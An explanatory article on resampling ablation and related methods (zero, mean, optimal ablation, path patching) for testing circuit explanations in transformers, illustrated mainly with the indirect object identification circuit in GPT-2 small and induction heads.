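# Resampling ablation: testing whether the unexplained parts of a neural network matter

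## What it means to say that part of a network does not matter

Resampling ablation is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. An explanation in this field usually attributes some behaviour to a small part of the network, which implies that the rest does not matter for that behaviour. To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the internal values of the rest of the network with those it produced on another input, and measures how much the output changes.

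If resampling part of a network barely changes the network's behavior, that supports an explanation that ignores the part. The strength of that support depends on what the explanation's author meant by "ignore", because the word can refer to several claims, some much stronger than others.

### From activations to circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, using weights that are fixed after training. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit.

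Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, at each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP layers, short for multilayer perceptrons, transform the vector at each position on its own. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture that later circuit work builds on: each position has a running total, the residual stream, and every component reads from that total and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the total into a plain sum:

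final residual stream = input embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The input embedding is the vector that stands for the token and its position. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so the sum has 157 terms at every position. A researcher can easily replace one term with another, but the effects are harder to trace because every later component takes the altered total as input and may change its own output.

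A computational graph represents the same computation as nodes, which compute values, and edges, which carry them. In a transformer's graph, each component has an incoming edge from every component in earlier layers. A circuit is the subset of nodes or edges that, according to an explanation, is responsible for a behaviour, and the rest of the graph is the unexplained part.

### The running example: 26 heads in GPT-2 small

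In the text "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 and places and objects from lists of common words. On 100,000 of these sentences, the network ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature.

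The circuit that Wang and colleagues published contains 26 attention heads, each of which counts only at particular token positions, so that it covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. It carries out a three-step procedure:

1. Duplicate Token Heads, working at the second "John", detect that this name has already appeared.
2. S-Inhibition Heads bring that signal to the end of the text, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
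3. Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

There are four more classes of heads. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, and the paper's explanation for this is only speculative. Backup Name Mover Heads start copying the name when a researcher disables the regular Name Movers.

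The explanation implies that the other 99% of head-and-position pairs contribute little. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced each pair's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This preserved information about the grammar but removed the useful clue, a repeated name. The circuit kept 87% of the network's performance.

The 87% figure applies only to attention heads, because the experiment left the MLPs, layer normalisation and embeddings running as usual. It does not mean that 26 heads explain 87% of what GPT-2 small does on this task. In early trials, Wang and colleagues found that the network could still do the task without any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but could not do it once they removed every MLP after the first.

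There are also signs that the circuit is missing some heads. If it contained every head that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should lower the performance of both equally. It did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, but a greedy search for the worst set found one where the two differed by 87% of the network's original performance.

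The circuit is also not the only one that works, so a part of the network that can be removed without harm is not necessarily incapable of doing the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that could do IOI with all other edges set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges it had already picked. They found one set of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289 that shared only 96, and each on its own chose the right name every time. If the smaller set is taken as the explanation, 93% of the larger set falls in the unexplained part, even though the larger set can also do the task on its own.

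### Notation and measures

The network's output on a reference input x, the input under test, is f(x). Its output on x when the unexplained part's activations come from a source input x' is f(x; x'). To compute f(x; x'), the researcher first runs the network on x' and stores the activations of every unexplained component, then runs it on x and replaces those components' activations with the stored values as the computation reaches them. The circuit's components compute normally from their inputs, which the replacement may have changed. Researchers sometimes use zeros, averages or optimised values instead of activations from another input.

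The change in output is

D(x, x') = f(x; x') − f(x)

If x' is the same as x, nothing has changed and D is zero.

The subtraction requires f to be a single number, but a language model's raw output is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers commonly use three measures to reduce the logits or probabilities to a single number.

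The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on IOI, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit alone averaged about 3.10, which makes the right name about 22 times as likely. The 87% above is the circuit's average divided by the full model's.

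The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. The loss is zero if that probability was 100%, and 0.71 nats if it was 49%.

KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. If p(t) is the probability of token t before the replacement and q(t) its probability afterwards, then

D(x, x') = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over every token t

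which takes the place of the subtraction. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The measures can disagree about the same experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, partly because it cancels out the effect of components that raise "Mary" and "John" equally, which have more to do with expecting a name than with choosing one. They also warn that it can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell. KL divergence measures any change in the output, including many that are irrelevant to the task.

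It also has no sign, and the sign matters because replacing outputs can improve performance. A positive D means harm when f is the loss and improvement when f is the logit difference. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the model performed better with the outputs of all but 189 attention heads replaced than it did intact. This would be a complete success on a score that measures only performance. It would be a discrepancy under KL divergence, which seems closer to the truth if the aim was to explain what the intact model does.

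### Three claims

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a method for testing a whole explanation at once, distinguishes two things people mean when they call a component unimportant.

Saying that a component does not matter can mean that it is unused: nothing downstream depends on its activations. Those activations could then be replaced with any numbers, however large, without changing the network's behaviour. Redwood Research notes that such a replacement would destroy the behaviour of real networks, so people seldom want to claim this.

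The other meaning is that the component is uninformative. The network may depend on its activations having their usual range and average, but they hold no information relevant to the behaviour under study. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may come to rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so that setting the head to zero does damage even if it carries no information about the names. The natural test is to replace the component's activations with those from another input, chosen at random. The activations then look normal but no longer have any connection with the right answer.

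A further claim is that the component is inert, meaning that no replacement from any allowed source input changes the output on any allowed reference input. In symbols, D(x, x') = 0 for every pair. In practice, one would accept |D(x, x')| below some small bound.

An unused component is always inert, and an inert component is always uninformative, but the reverse is not true in either case. For example, suppose a later neuron responds only to values above 10, and the component feeding it never produces more than 2. The component is inert because no activation it can actually produce makes a difference, but it is not unused, because replacing its activation with 50 would change the output.

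The difference between uninformative and inert matters more for what follows. In a hypothetical, simplified IOI network, the circuit always adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right name. One component outside the circuit adds 0.5 if the sentence mentions a drink and subtracts 0.5 if it does not. Half the sentences mention a drink, regardless of which name is right.

| Reference input x | Source input x' | f(x) | f(x; x') | D(x, x') |
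|---|---|---|---|---|
| drink | drink | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| drink | no drink | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| no drink | drink | 2.5 | 3.5 | +1 |
| no drink | no drink | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The component carries no information about the names. When x and x' are drawn independently, the four rows are equally likely, so D averages zero. The average loss, counting only the two names, also stays at 0.054 nats. But the component still affects the output. Half of all replacements change the logit difference by 1. When the original sentence mentions a drink and the source sentence does not, the replacement lowers the probability of "Mary" from 97.1% to 92.4%. Setting the component's value to −10 would lower the logit difference to −7 and make the network answer "John".

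Average KL divergence here is about 0.012 nats, which is small but not zero, because KL divergence compares the two outputs on each input before averaging. With average loss and average logit difference, a gain on one sentence can cancel a loss on another. Redwood Research defines a behaviour as the expected value of some function over a dataset, so averaging is part of the question. A researcher who accepts that definition is testing whether the component is uninformative. If it is, the average change should be near zero, but that result is little evidence of whether the component is inert.

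In a real network, unlike in the toy example, other parts may compensate for the part that is altered. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Judged by that experiment alone, the heads that normally write the answer would seem unimportant. Replacing a part shows how the altered network behaves, but that network may produce its output differently from the original.

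Whether a component is inert also depends on which prompts the definition allows. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results hold only for the prompt distribution they were obtained on. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 0.7% of ordinary IOI sentences. That rose to 23.4% when Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". A component that is inert on the 15 templates could easily matter on these altered prompts.

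These distinctions matter most for ambitious interpretability. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* describes its goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Part of the appeal is that a complete explanation would let researchers say that nothing important lies outside it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, connects this to safety. People want to be able to say that a model will never lie to them or never manipulate them, while machine learning ordinarily deals in expected values over a distribution. Olah hopes that researchers could enumerate everything a network represents and so have a way to reason about all of its behaviour, though the essay calls this hope vague and highly speculative. Barez and colleagues also recommend the ambitious approach to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term, but they add that its results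 still come mostly from small, controlled settings. Such a guarantee requires the unexplained part to have little or no effect, whatever input the model meets. Showing that it is uninformative on average over a chosen dataset is a much weaker result.

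## What to put in place of a removed activation: zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

Researchers who remove an activation must put something in its place, because later components still need an input. The usual choices are zeros, the component's average activation, its activation on another input, and a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. These replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, and researchers do not agree on which is best.

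### Four kinds of ablation

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let g(x, c) be the network's output on x when c replaces that activation. Then g(x, a(x)) is the normal output f(x), and g(x, a(x')) is f(x; x'). E is the average over a dataset of inputs X.

| Ablation | Output | Replacement | What a small effect suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | g(x, 0) | Zeros | The network can do without the component's output |
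| Mean | g(x, m) | m = E[a(X)] | The network needs at most a fixed offset from the component |
| Resample | g(x, a(x')) | Activation on a source input x', drawn independently of x | The activation does not need to match the input |
| Optimal | g(x, c*) | c* = the c that minimises E[L(g(X, c), f(X))] | Some constant works about as well as the real activation |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimised values in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In their formula, L measures how far the altered output is from the intact network's output. For language models, L is the KL divergence. No equation gives the optimised value c* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

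Zero ablation deletes the component's term from the residual stream, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. The damage may come only from losing the fixed offset that Wang and colleagues described. Mean ablation keeps that offset and removes the variation. Resample ablation keeps both, and is the natural test of whether a component is uninformative. Optimal ablation instead measures how well the network could have performed without the information in the component.

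None of these four replacements contains any information about the reference input, but some other methods keep a little. For example, a researcher can pair each reference input with a source input that has the same wording but different names, so that the replacement still fits the grammar. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and treat it separately, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts it as resample ablation. Resampling from a paired prompt can give quite different numbers from resampling from a random one.

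### Redwood Research's case for resampling

Redwood Research prefers random resampling to zeros and means for three reasons.

One problem with zero and mean ablation is that the network may never produce the replacement activation itself. Suppose a component outputs 3 for a singular subject and −3 for a plural one. Its mean is 0, which it never outputs, so training never shaped how later components respond to that value. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares this to averaging the word embeddings for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not produce "mediocre". The paper still uses mean ablation, but only to disrupt the information at a position, not as a neutral state.

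Second, the effect on performance can be arbitrary. Redwood Research imagines a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module is set to its mean activation, even though the module is unimportant for the data under study. Mean ablation makes the model worse if it usually guesses too high on those data, and better if it usually guesses too low. The module would look useful in the first case, but neither result is evidence of what it does in the intact model.

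The third is that a network may rely on variation that zeros and means remove. Redwood Research's example is a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it learns to work without them. The network has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean activation is zero, zero and mean ablation of M2 both look exactly like dropout, so M3 takes over, performance hardly falls, and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling instead gives M2 a normal-looking activation from another input, so M3 stays inactive, the network uses the wrong value, and performance falls significantly.

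Whether this example counts against zero ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know. Li and Janson think zero ablation is accurate for networks trained with dropout, because later components have learned to treat zero as a sign of missing information. The network can do almost as well without M2. But an explanation that leaves out M2 is wrong about how the intact network gets its answer, and resampling would reveal this but zero ablation would not.

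Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI give the most direct reply to all three arguments in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), where they used mean ablation to validate their circuits. They argue that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the parts it is supposed to ignore, and that they should then do harm much more often than good. This would tend to lower a circuit's score, so a good score is still good evidence. To address lost variation, they also removed the circuit itself and checked that performance collapsed.

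They are right that the last check reduces the risk, but it does not eliminate it. In the three-module example, someone might propose M1 and M3 as the circuit. Removing both would do damage because the network needs M1, so the check would not reveal the mistake about M2. It also seems too optimistic to expect mean ablation to err only by making the score too low. If a component adds noise to the output, replacing it with its mean removes the noise and improves the score.

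### The case against: false information

Replacing a component's activation with its value on a random source input x' removes information about the reference input x and inserts specific, incorrect information. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the network process x as if it were x', or it can create a conflict, absent from training, between the replaced component and the others.

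Li and Janson's simplest example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x', and one component that encodes which input is present. The classifier gives the right label a probability of 100%. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original output. Replacing the component's activation with its activation on the other input makes the classifier put 100% on the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite. Li and Janson want a measure of importance to reflect only the first divergence.

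Li and Janson use optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. It replaces a component's activation with the constant c* that minimises R(c), the average damage from using the constant c. Random resampling draws c from the component's own activations, so its expected damage is an average of R(c) over those draws. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, so optimal ablation never does more damage on average than resampling. It also never does more than zero or mean ablation, since each of those uses one particular constant. The optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacement values do, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from those values to spoofing.

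They measured the difference on IOI in GPT-2 small by ablating each attention head and MLP separately and recording the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

| | Zero | Mean | Random resample | Paired resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
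| Rank correlation with paired resampling | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

On average, random resampling did 16 times as much damage as optimal ablation, and not much less than zero ablation. Among whole circuits of 1,000 edges, with the rest of the graph ablated, the best under optimal ablation had 88% lower divergence than the best under random resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than under paired resampling.

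Part of this gap arises because IOI's templates vary, so a random source input may have a name where the reference input has a verb. Li and Janson report that random resampling did relatively little damage on another task, in which the model completes a year in a sentence and all the prompts share one template. The IOI figures show that spoofing can dominate the result, but not how large it typically is.

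Optimal ablation searches for the most favourable constant, so it may bring out a mechanism that the intact network does not use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but doubt that a network would waste capacity on many dormant mechanisms if the task is complex enough. Their doubt looks less justified for IOI, because Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate sets of edges in GPT-2 that could each do the task. Low damage under optimal ablation also shows only that one value works, and reveals little about the values that the component actually takes.

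### Combinations that never occur together

Redwood Research's first argument also applies to resampling, in a different form. The component does produce the replacement activation on some input, but that activation may never occur alongside the activations in the rest of the network. In an IOI test, for example, the circuit may be processing a sentence about Mary and John while the rest of the network holds activations from a sentence about Alice and Bob.

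*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual coordinates between activations makes it nearly unavoidable to create some that the network never produces. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and always lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. With enough swaps, this will happen unless the possible activations form a box whose sides line up with the axes, where any value of one number can occur with any value of the other.

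Grant and colleagues call an impossible combination of activations harmless if later computation ignores the difference, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not use. Li and Janson note that the values of most neurons are almost fixed by the others in the same layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination with almost no chance of occurring naturally. If such combinations alone made a test invalid, no form of ablation would be valid.

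In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) replaced activations to change a model's answer, then checked whether each success depended on neurons being outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a method that optimises its replacements while avoiding the directions that normally carry the answer. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary resampling, but the check can miss unusual combinations of activations in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

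### A worked example: s + u

A two-term example shows what mean ablation and resampling each measure. Suppose a network outputs s + u, where u is independent of s and has mean zero and variance v. A researcher hypothesises that s accounts for the network's performance and u can be ignored. To test this, the researcher replaces u and measures the output's mean squared error against the correct label.

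Mean ablation and zero ablation both replace u with 0 here, which is also the optimal constant. Resampling replaces u with u', an independent draw from the same distribution. Let n be the variance of any independent noise in the label.

| Label | Error of intact network | Error after mean ablation | Error after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + noise | v + n | n | v + n |
| s + u | 0 | v | 2v |
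| s + u/2 | v/4 | v/4 | 5v/4 |

In the first row, u is only noise. Mean ablation lowers the error by v, which shows that u makes the network worse. Resampling replaces one noise value with another and leaves the error unchanged, which shows that u carries no information about the label. Both conclusions are correct, but if the aim is to explain why the network's error is as large as it is, resampling gives the right total, while mean ablation gives one that is too low by v.

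In the second row, the label depends on u. Mean ablation gives a mean squared error of v, the variance of u, because the mean is the best guess for an unknown u. After resampling, the error is u' − u, which has variance 2v. Half of that comes from losing the true value and half from inserting a false one. Both tests show that u matters, but the error is twice as large under resampling, which is Li and Janson's objection in its simplest form.

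Resampling gives the better result in the third row. Here u is informative, but the network gives it twice the weight it should. Mean ablation removes both useful information and excess variation, and their effects on the error cancel, so u appears not to matter. Resampling raises the error by v. More generally, if the label contains ρu, mean ablation changes the error by (2ρ − 1)v and resampling changes it by 2ρv. In this model, resampling leaves the error unchanged exactly when ρ is zero, meaning that u carries no information about the label.

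All of this assumes that the researcher scores the output against the label. Li and Janson score it against the intact network's output instead, so the label no longer affects the result. Mean ablation then increases the loss by v and resampling by 2v in every row, even when u is pure noise. They describe a similar case, in which a model computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise to it. An explanation that leaves out the noise is satisfactory if the target is the label, but not if the target is the model's actual output.

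### What researchers use now

No single method is standard in 2025 and 2026, but shared benchmarks have settled on paired resampling. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it in all their evaluations in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, citing the argument that components should only take values they would actually produce. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the same procedure. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend taking replacements from other prompts, mainly because a well-chosen pair of prompts differs in only one feature.

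Mueller and colleagues also compared replacements for finding circuits, using the same fast search method each time. On IOI in GPT-2, they measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is best. Circuits found with paired resampling scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation. These scores are weaker evidence for paired resampling than they appear, because the evaluation also used it, and the authors expected that to favour circuits found in the same way. They also tested a model whose true circuit they knew, and scored how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and paired resampling 0.73.

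Individual studies use different replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates all its circuits with mean ablation. Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because random resampling was much harder to pass in early tests. They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts could miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so the swap doesn't disrupt the copying of that name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the edges outside its circuits. Zero ablation is still common for single attention heads, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026).

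Some papers now run their experiments with more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros and reruns its main experiments with means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four replacements when looking for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with random resampling and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own ranking method scored at least 0.941 with every replacement, so in this test the ranking method mattered more than the replacement value. Such checks are not yet routine, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement value implicit.

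## What to remove: components, paths and combinations of components

In a resampling test, a researcher has to choose what to replace as well as what to replace it with. A component's output usually goes to many later components, so the researcher can replace it everywhere or only along certain connections. The researcher also has to decide which components to replace together, because a component that seems unimportant when replaced alone may matter when others are replaced too.

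### Replacing a whole component or one connection

Replacing a whole component changes the input to every later component. The resulting change in the model's output is the component's total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from the direct effect, which is the change in output when all other components keep their reference activations.

The total effect is too coarse to test some explanations. S-Inhibition Heads, for example, are supposed to matter in IOI because they change where the Name Mover Heads attend. Replacing an S-Inhibition Head's whole output cannot test this, since it also changes what every other later component receives. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, gives to another, the receiver:

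1. Run the network on the source input x' and store the sender's activation a(x').
2. Run the network on the reference input x and store all the activations, including a(x).
3. Take the receiver's input from the reference run, subtract a(x) and add a(x').
4. Recompute the receiver from this new input, then let later components respond to its new output. They still get a(x) from the sender itself.

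Step 3 is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If r(x) is the receiver's usual input, its new input is

r(x) − a(x) + a(x')

and every other term stays the same. Layer normalisation comes after the sum, so the receiver rescales the new total in the usual way. The calculation is simplest when the receiver is the final output. If the last rescaling factor σ stays at its reference value, the change in the logits is

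W(a(x') − a(x)) / σ

where W is the fixed matrix that turns the residual stream into logits.

An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and path patching can alter the input to one of these without altering the others. The head compares its query with the keys to determine how much to attend to each position, and the values are the information it copies from those positions.

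Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit, working backwards from the output. Their source inputs were the sentences with three unrelated names. Patching each head's connection to the output greatly lowered the logit difference for three heads, the first Name Movers, and greatly raised it for two, the Negative Name Movers. They then found four S-Inhibition Heads by patching connections into the Name Movers' queries, and found the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads by patching connections into the S-Inhibition Heads' values. In this version of the method, the change can pass through MLPs on its way to the receiver but not through another attention head.

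### Paths from input to output

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use the same name for a more general method, which can test any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Here x appears four times, once for each path through the network. "Treeifying" the graph means giving each path its own copy of the input:

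G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The copy x₃ goes through both layers, x₂ goes only through f₁, x₁ goes only through f₀, and x₀ skips both. To test an explanation, a researcher sets the copies on the important paths to the reference input and the other copies to the source input.

For instance, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a reference input of 1 and a source input of 2.

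| Replaced with its value on the source input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| Everything f₀ sends | (4 + 1)² + 4 + 1 | 30 |
| Only what f₀ sends to f₁ | (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 28 |
| Only what f₀ sends to the output | (2 + 1)² + 4 + 1 | 14 |

Replacing all of f₀ changes the output by 18, of which 16 comes through f₁ and 2 through the direct connection from f₀ to the output. An explanation that ignored the direct connection would be off by 2 here, while one that ignored the connection to f₁ would be off by 16.

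The number of paths doubles with each attention or MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) paths, even if we treat each layer as one component and don't count token positions separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same source input for every unimportant path, so their software can compute each repeated term once and reuse it instead of building the full tree of paths.

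A hypothesis in their framework consists of a computational graph, a set of important paths, a distribution of paired reference and source inputs, and a measure of how much two outputs differ. It says where the behaviour comes from but not what the important parts compute. Any set of components can also be written as a set of paths, so the framework covers explanations of both kinds. They score a hypothesis by the proportion it explains:

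1 − (average difference with unimportant paths replaced) / (average difference with all paths replaced)

The score is 100% if every path counts as important and 0% if none does. It can be negative, because replacing some paths may disturb the output more than replacing all of them.

### Testing the usual account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A model with this ability predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the usual account, a previous token head in an early layer marks "athan" as having followed "N". When "N" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds a token with that mark and copies it.

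They tested this account on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using 100,000 passages of web text. The model had one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the absolute change in loss at each token, so improvements at some tokens could not offset damage at others. Replacing every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average, which served as the 0% mark.

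| What the induction heads may use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The current token for queries, the copied token for values, and the previous token head for keys | 28.2% |
| Also what first-layer heads pass on about those same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also a window of three recent tokens, for matching longer patterns | 55.2% |
| Also the identity of the token to copy, as a key for one of the heads | 73.5% |

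The last refinement came from looking at the tokens where replacement did the most damage. Many were parts of names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the heads also does what they call parroting, which is copying earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whether or not the surrounding pattern matches. In one passage, the intact model predicted "Folk" after "Newport" because that pair had appeared earlier, but the actual word was "Jazz". The model with replaced paths did better on that word because it was worse at induction.

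The usual account therefore describes one mechanism fairly well but does not adequately explain everything the two heads do. Part of the improvement comes simply from allowing more paths, since allowing all of them would give 100%. But the additions were few and made for specific reasons, and the last version still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

The GPT-2 experiment used prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a larger number. The experiment replaced paths through attention heads with paths from a prompt containing a different number, and left the MLPs' other inputs unchanged. In GPT-2 small, keeping only the paths through two heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and keeping eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%.

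The source prompts always contained a number, so the test examined how GPT-2 uses the value of N, not how it recognises that N is a number. Two other heads seem to help it recognise numbers. Adding random noise to the input of either head lowered the probability of a numerical answer from 88.1% to between 82% and 84%, while giving the head a different number had almost no effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. For example, if a network takes a majority vote among several identical components, any majority of them determines the answer, so an explanation can omit the others and still score 100%.

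### OR, AND and cancelling pairs

Redundancy is one of several reasons testing parts separately can give a different result from testing them together. Suppose two parts, A and B, both have the value 1 on the reference input and 0 on the source input.

| Output | Neither replaced | A replaced | B replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
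| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A − B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If a behaviour needs only one of two parts (A OR B), replacing either part alone changes nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. If it needs both (A AND B), replacing either one destroys the behaviour, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. If the output depends on their difference (A − B), the parts cancel, so removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

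Whether a test catches a mistake depends on which parts the explanation leaves out. Suppose components A and B form an OR, so either can do the job alone. If the explanation omits both, replacing the whole unexplained part reveals the error. If it includes A and omits B, the test replaces only B, nothing changes, and the explanation passes despite the omission. If A and B instead cancel each other's effects, the explanation passes when it omits both and fails when it omits only one.

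Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think an explanation should be allowed to omit two components that cancel each other, because together they contribute nothing on the inputs under study. This is partly why they use one source input for all unimportant paths. If a pair computes x and −x, and x' is the value of x on the shared source, the pair gives x' − x' = 0. With separate sources, it gives the difference between the values of x on two unrelated inputs. They accept that the cancellation may fail on other inputs. A claim that each omitted part is harmless by itself would need a stricter test.

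The strictest test would try every combination of unexplained parts. Each of n parts can be replaced or left alone, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. That is 1,048,576 for 20 parts and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Replacing a set of parts together tests only one combination. A researcher can search for a damaging combination without trying them all, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

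Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove an exact formula for what individual tests leave out. The effect of replacing a set of components is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For two parts,

interaction = effect of replacing both − effect of replacing A − effect of replacing B

where an effect is the drop in output. In the table, the interaction is +1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for A + B. It is also 0 for A − B, where the two effects simply have opposite signs. With 20 parts, testing each one separately gives 20 numbers and leaves 1,048,555 interaction terms unmeasured. Most of these may be tiny, but the individual tests cannot establish that.

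Running the test in the other direction reveals some of the components that the first direction misses. A researcher can insert reference activations into the source run, rather than source activations into the reference run, and see what restores the behaviour. Restoring either half of an OR brings the output back, so the test detects both halves. Restoring only one half of an AND does nothing, so this direction misses components that the original direction detects. On IOI with three-name source prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two directions ranked attention heads quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

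Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both directions to sort the edges of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They labelled an edge as part of an OR if they found it only in the restoring direction, and as part of an AND if they found it only in the usual direction. Edges in the same OR nearly always came from heads with the same function, while edges in an AND tended to come from heads with different functions. This match with the heads' known functions is the more persuasive evidence for the labels. Removing one edge of an OR also had little effect, but that is weak confirmation because the labels already depended on a similar test.

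### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The Backup Name Mover Heads are the best-known case of this problem. Wang and colleagues found them by disabling all three Name Movers and then patching every head's connection to the output again. They kept the eight heads with the largest effects. Four of these behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy the subject.

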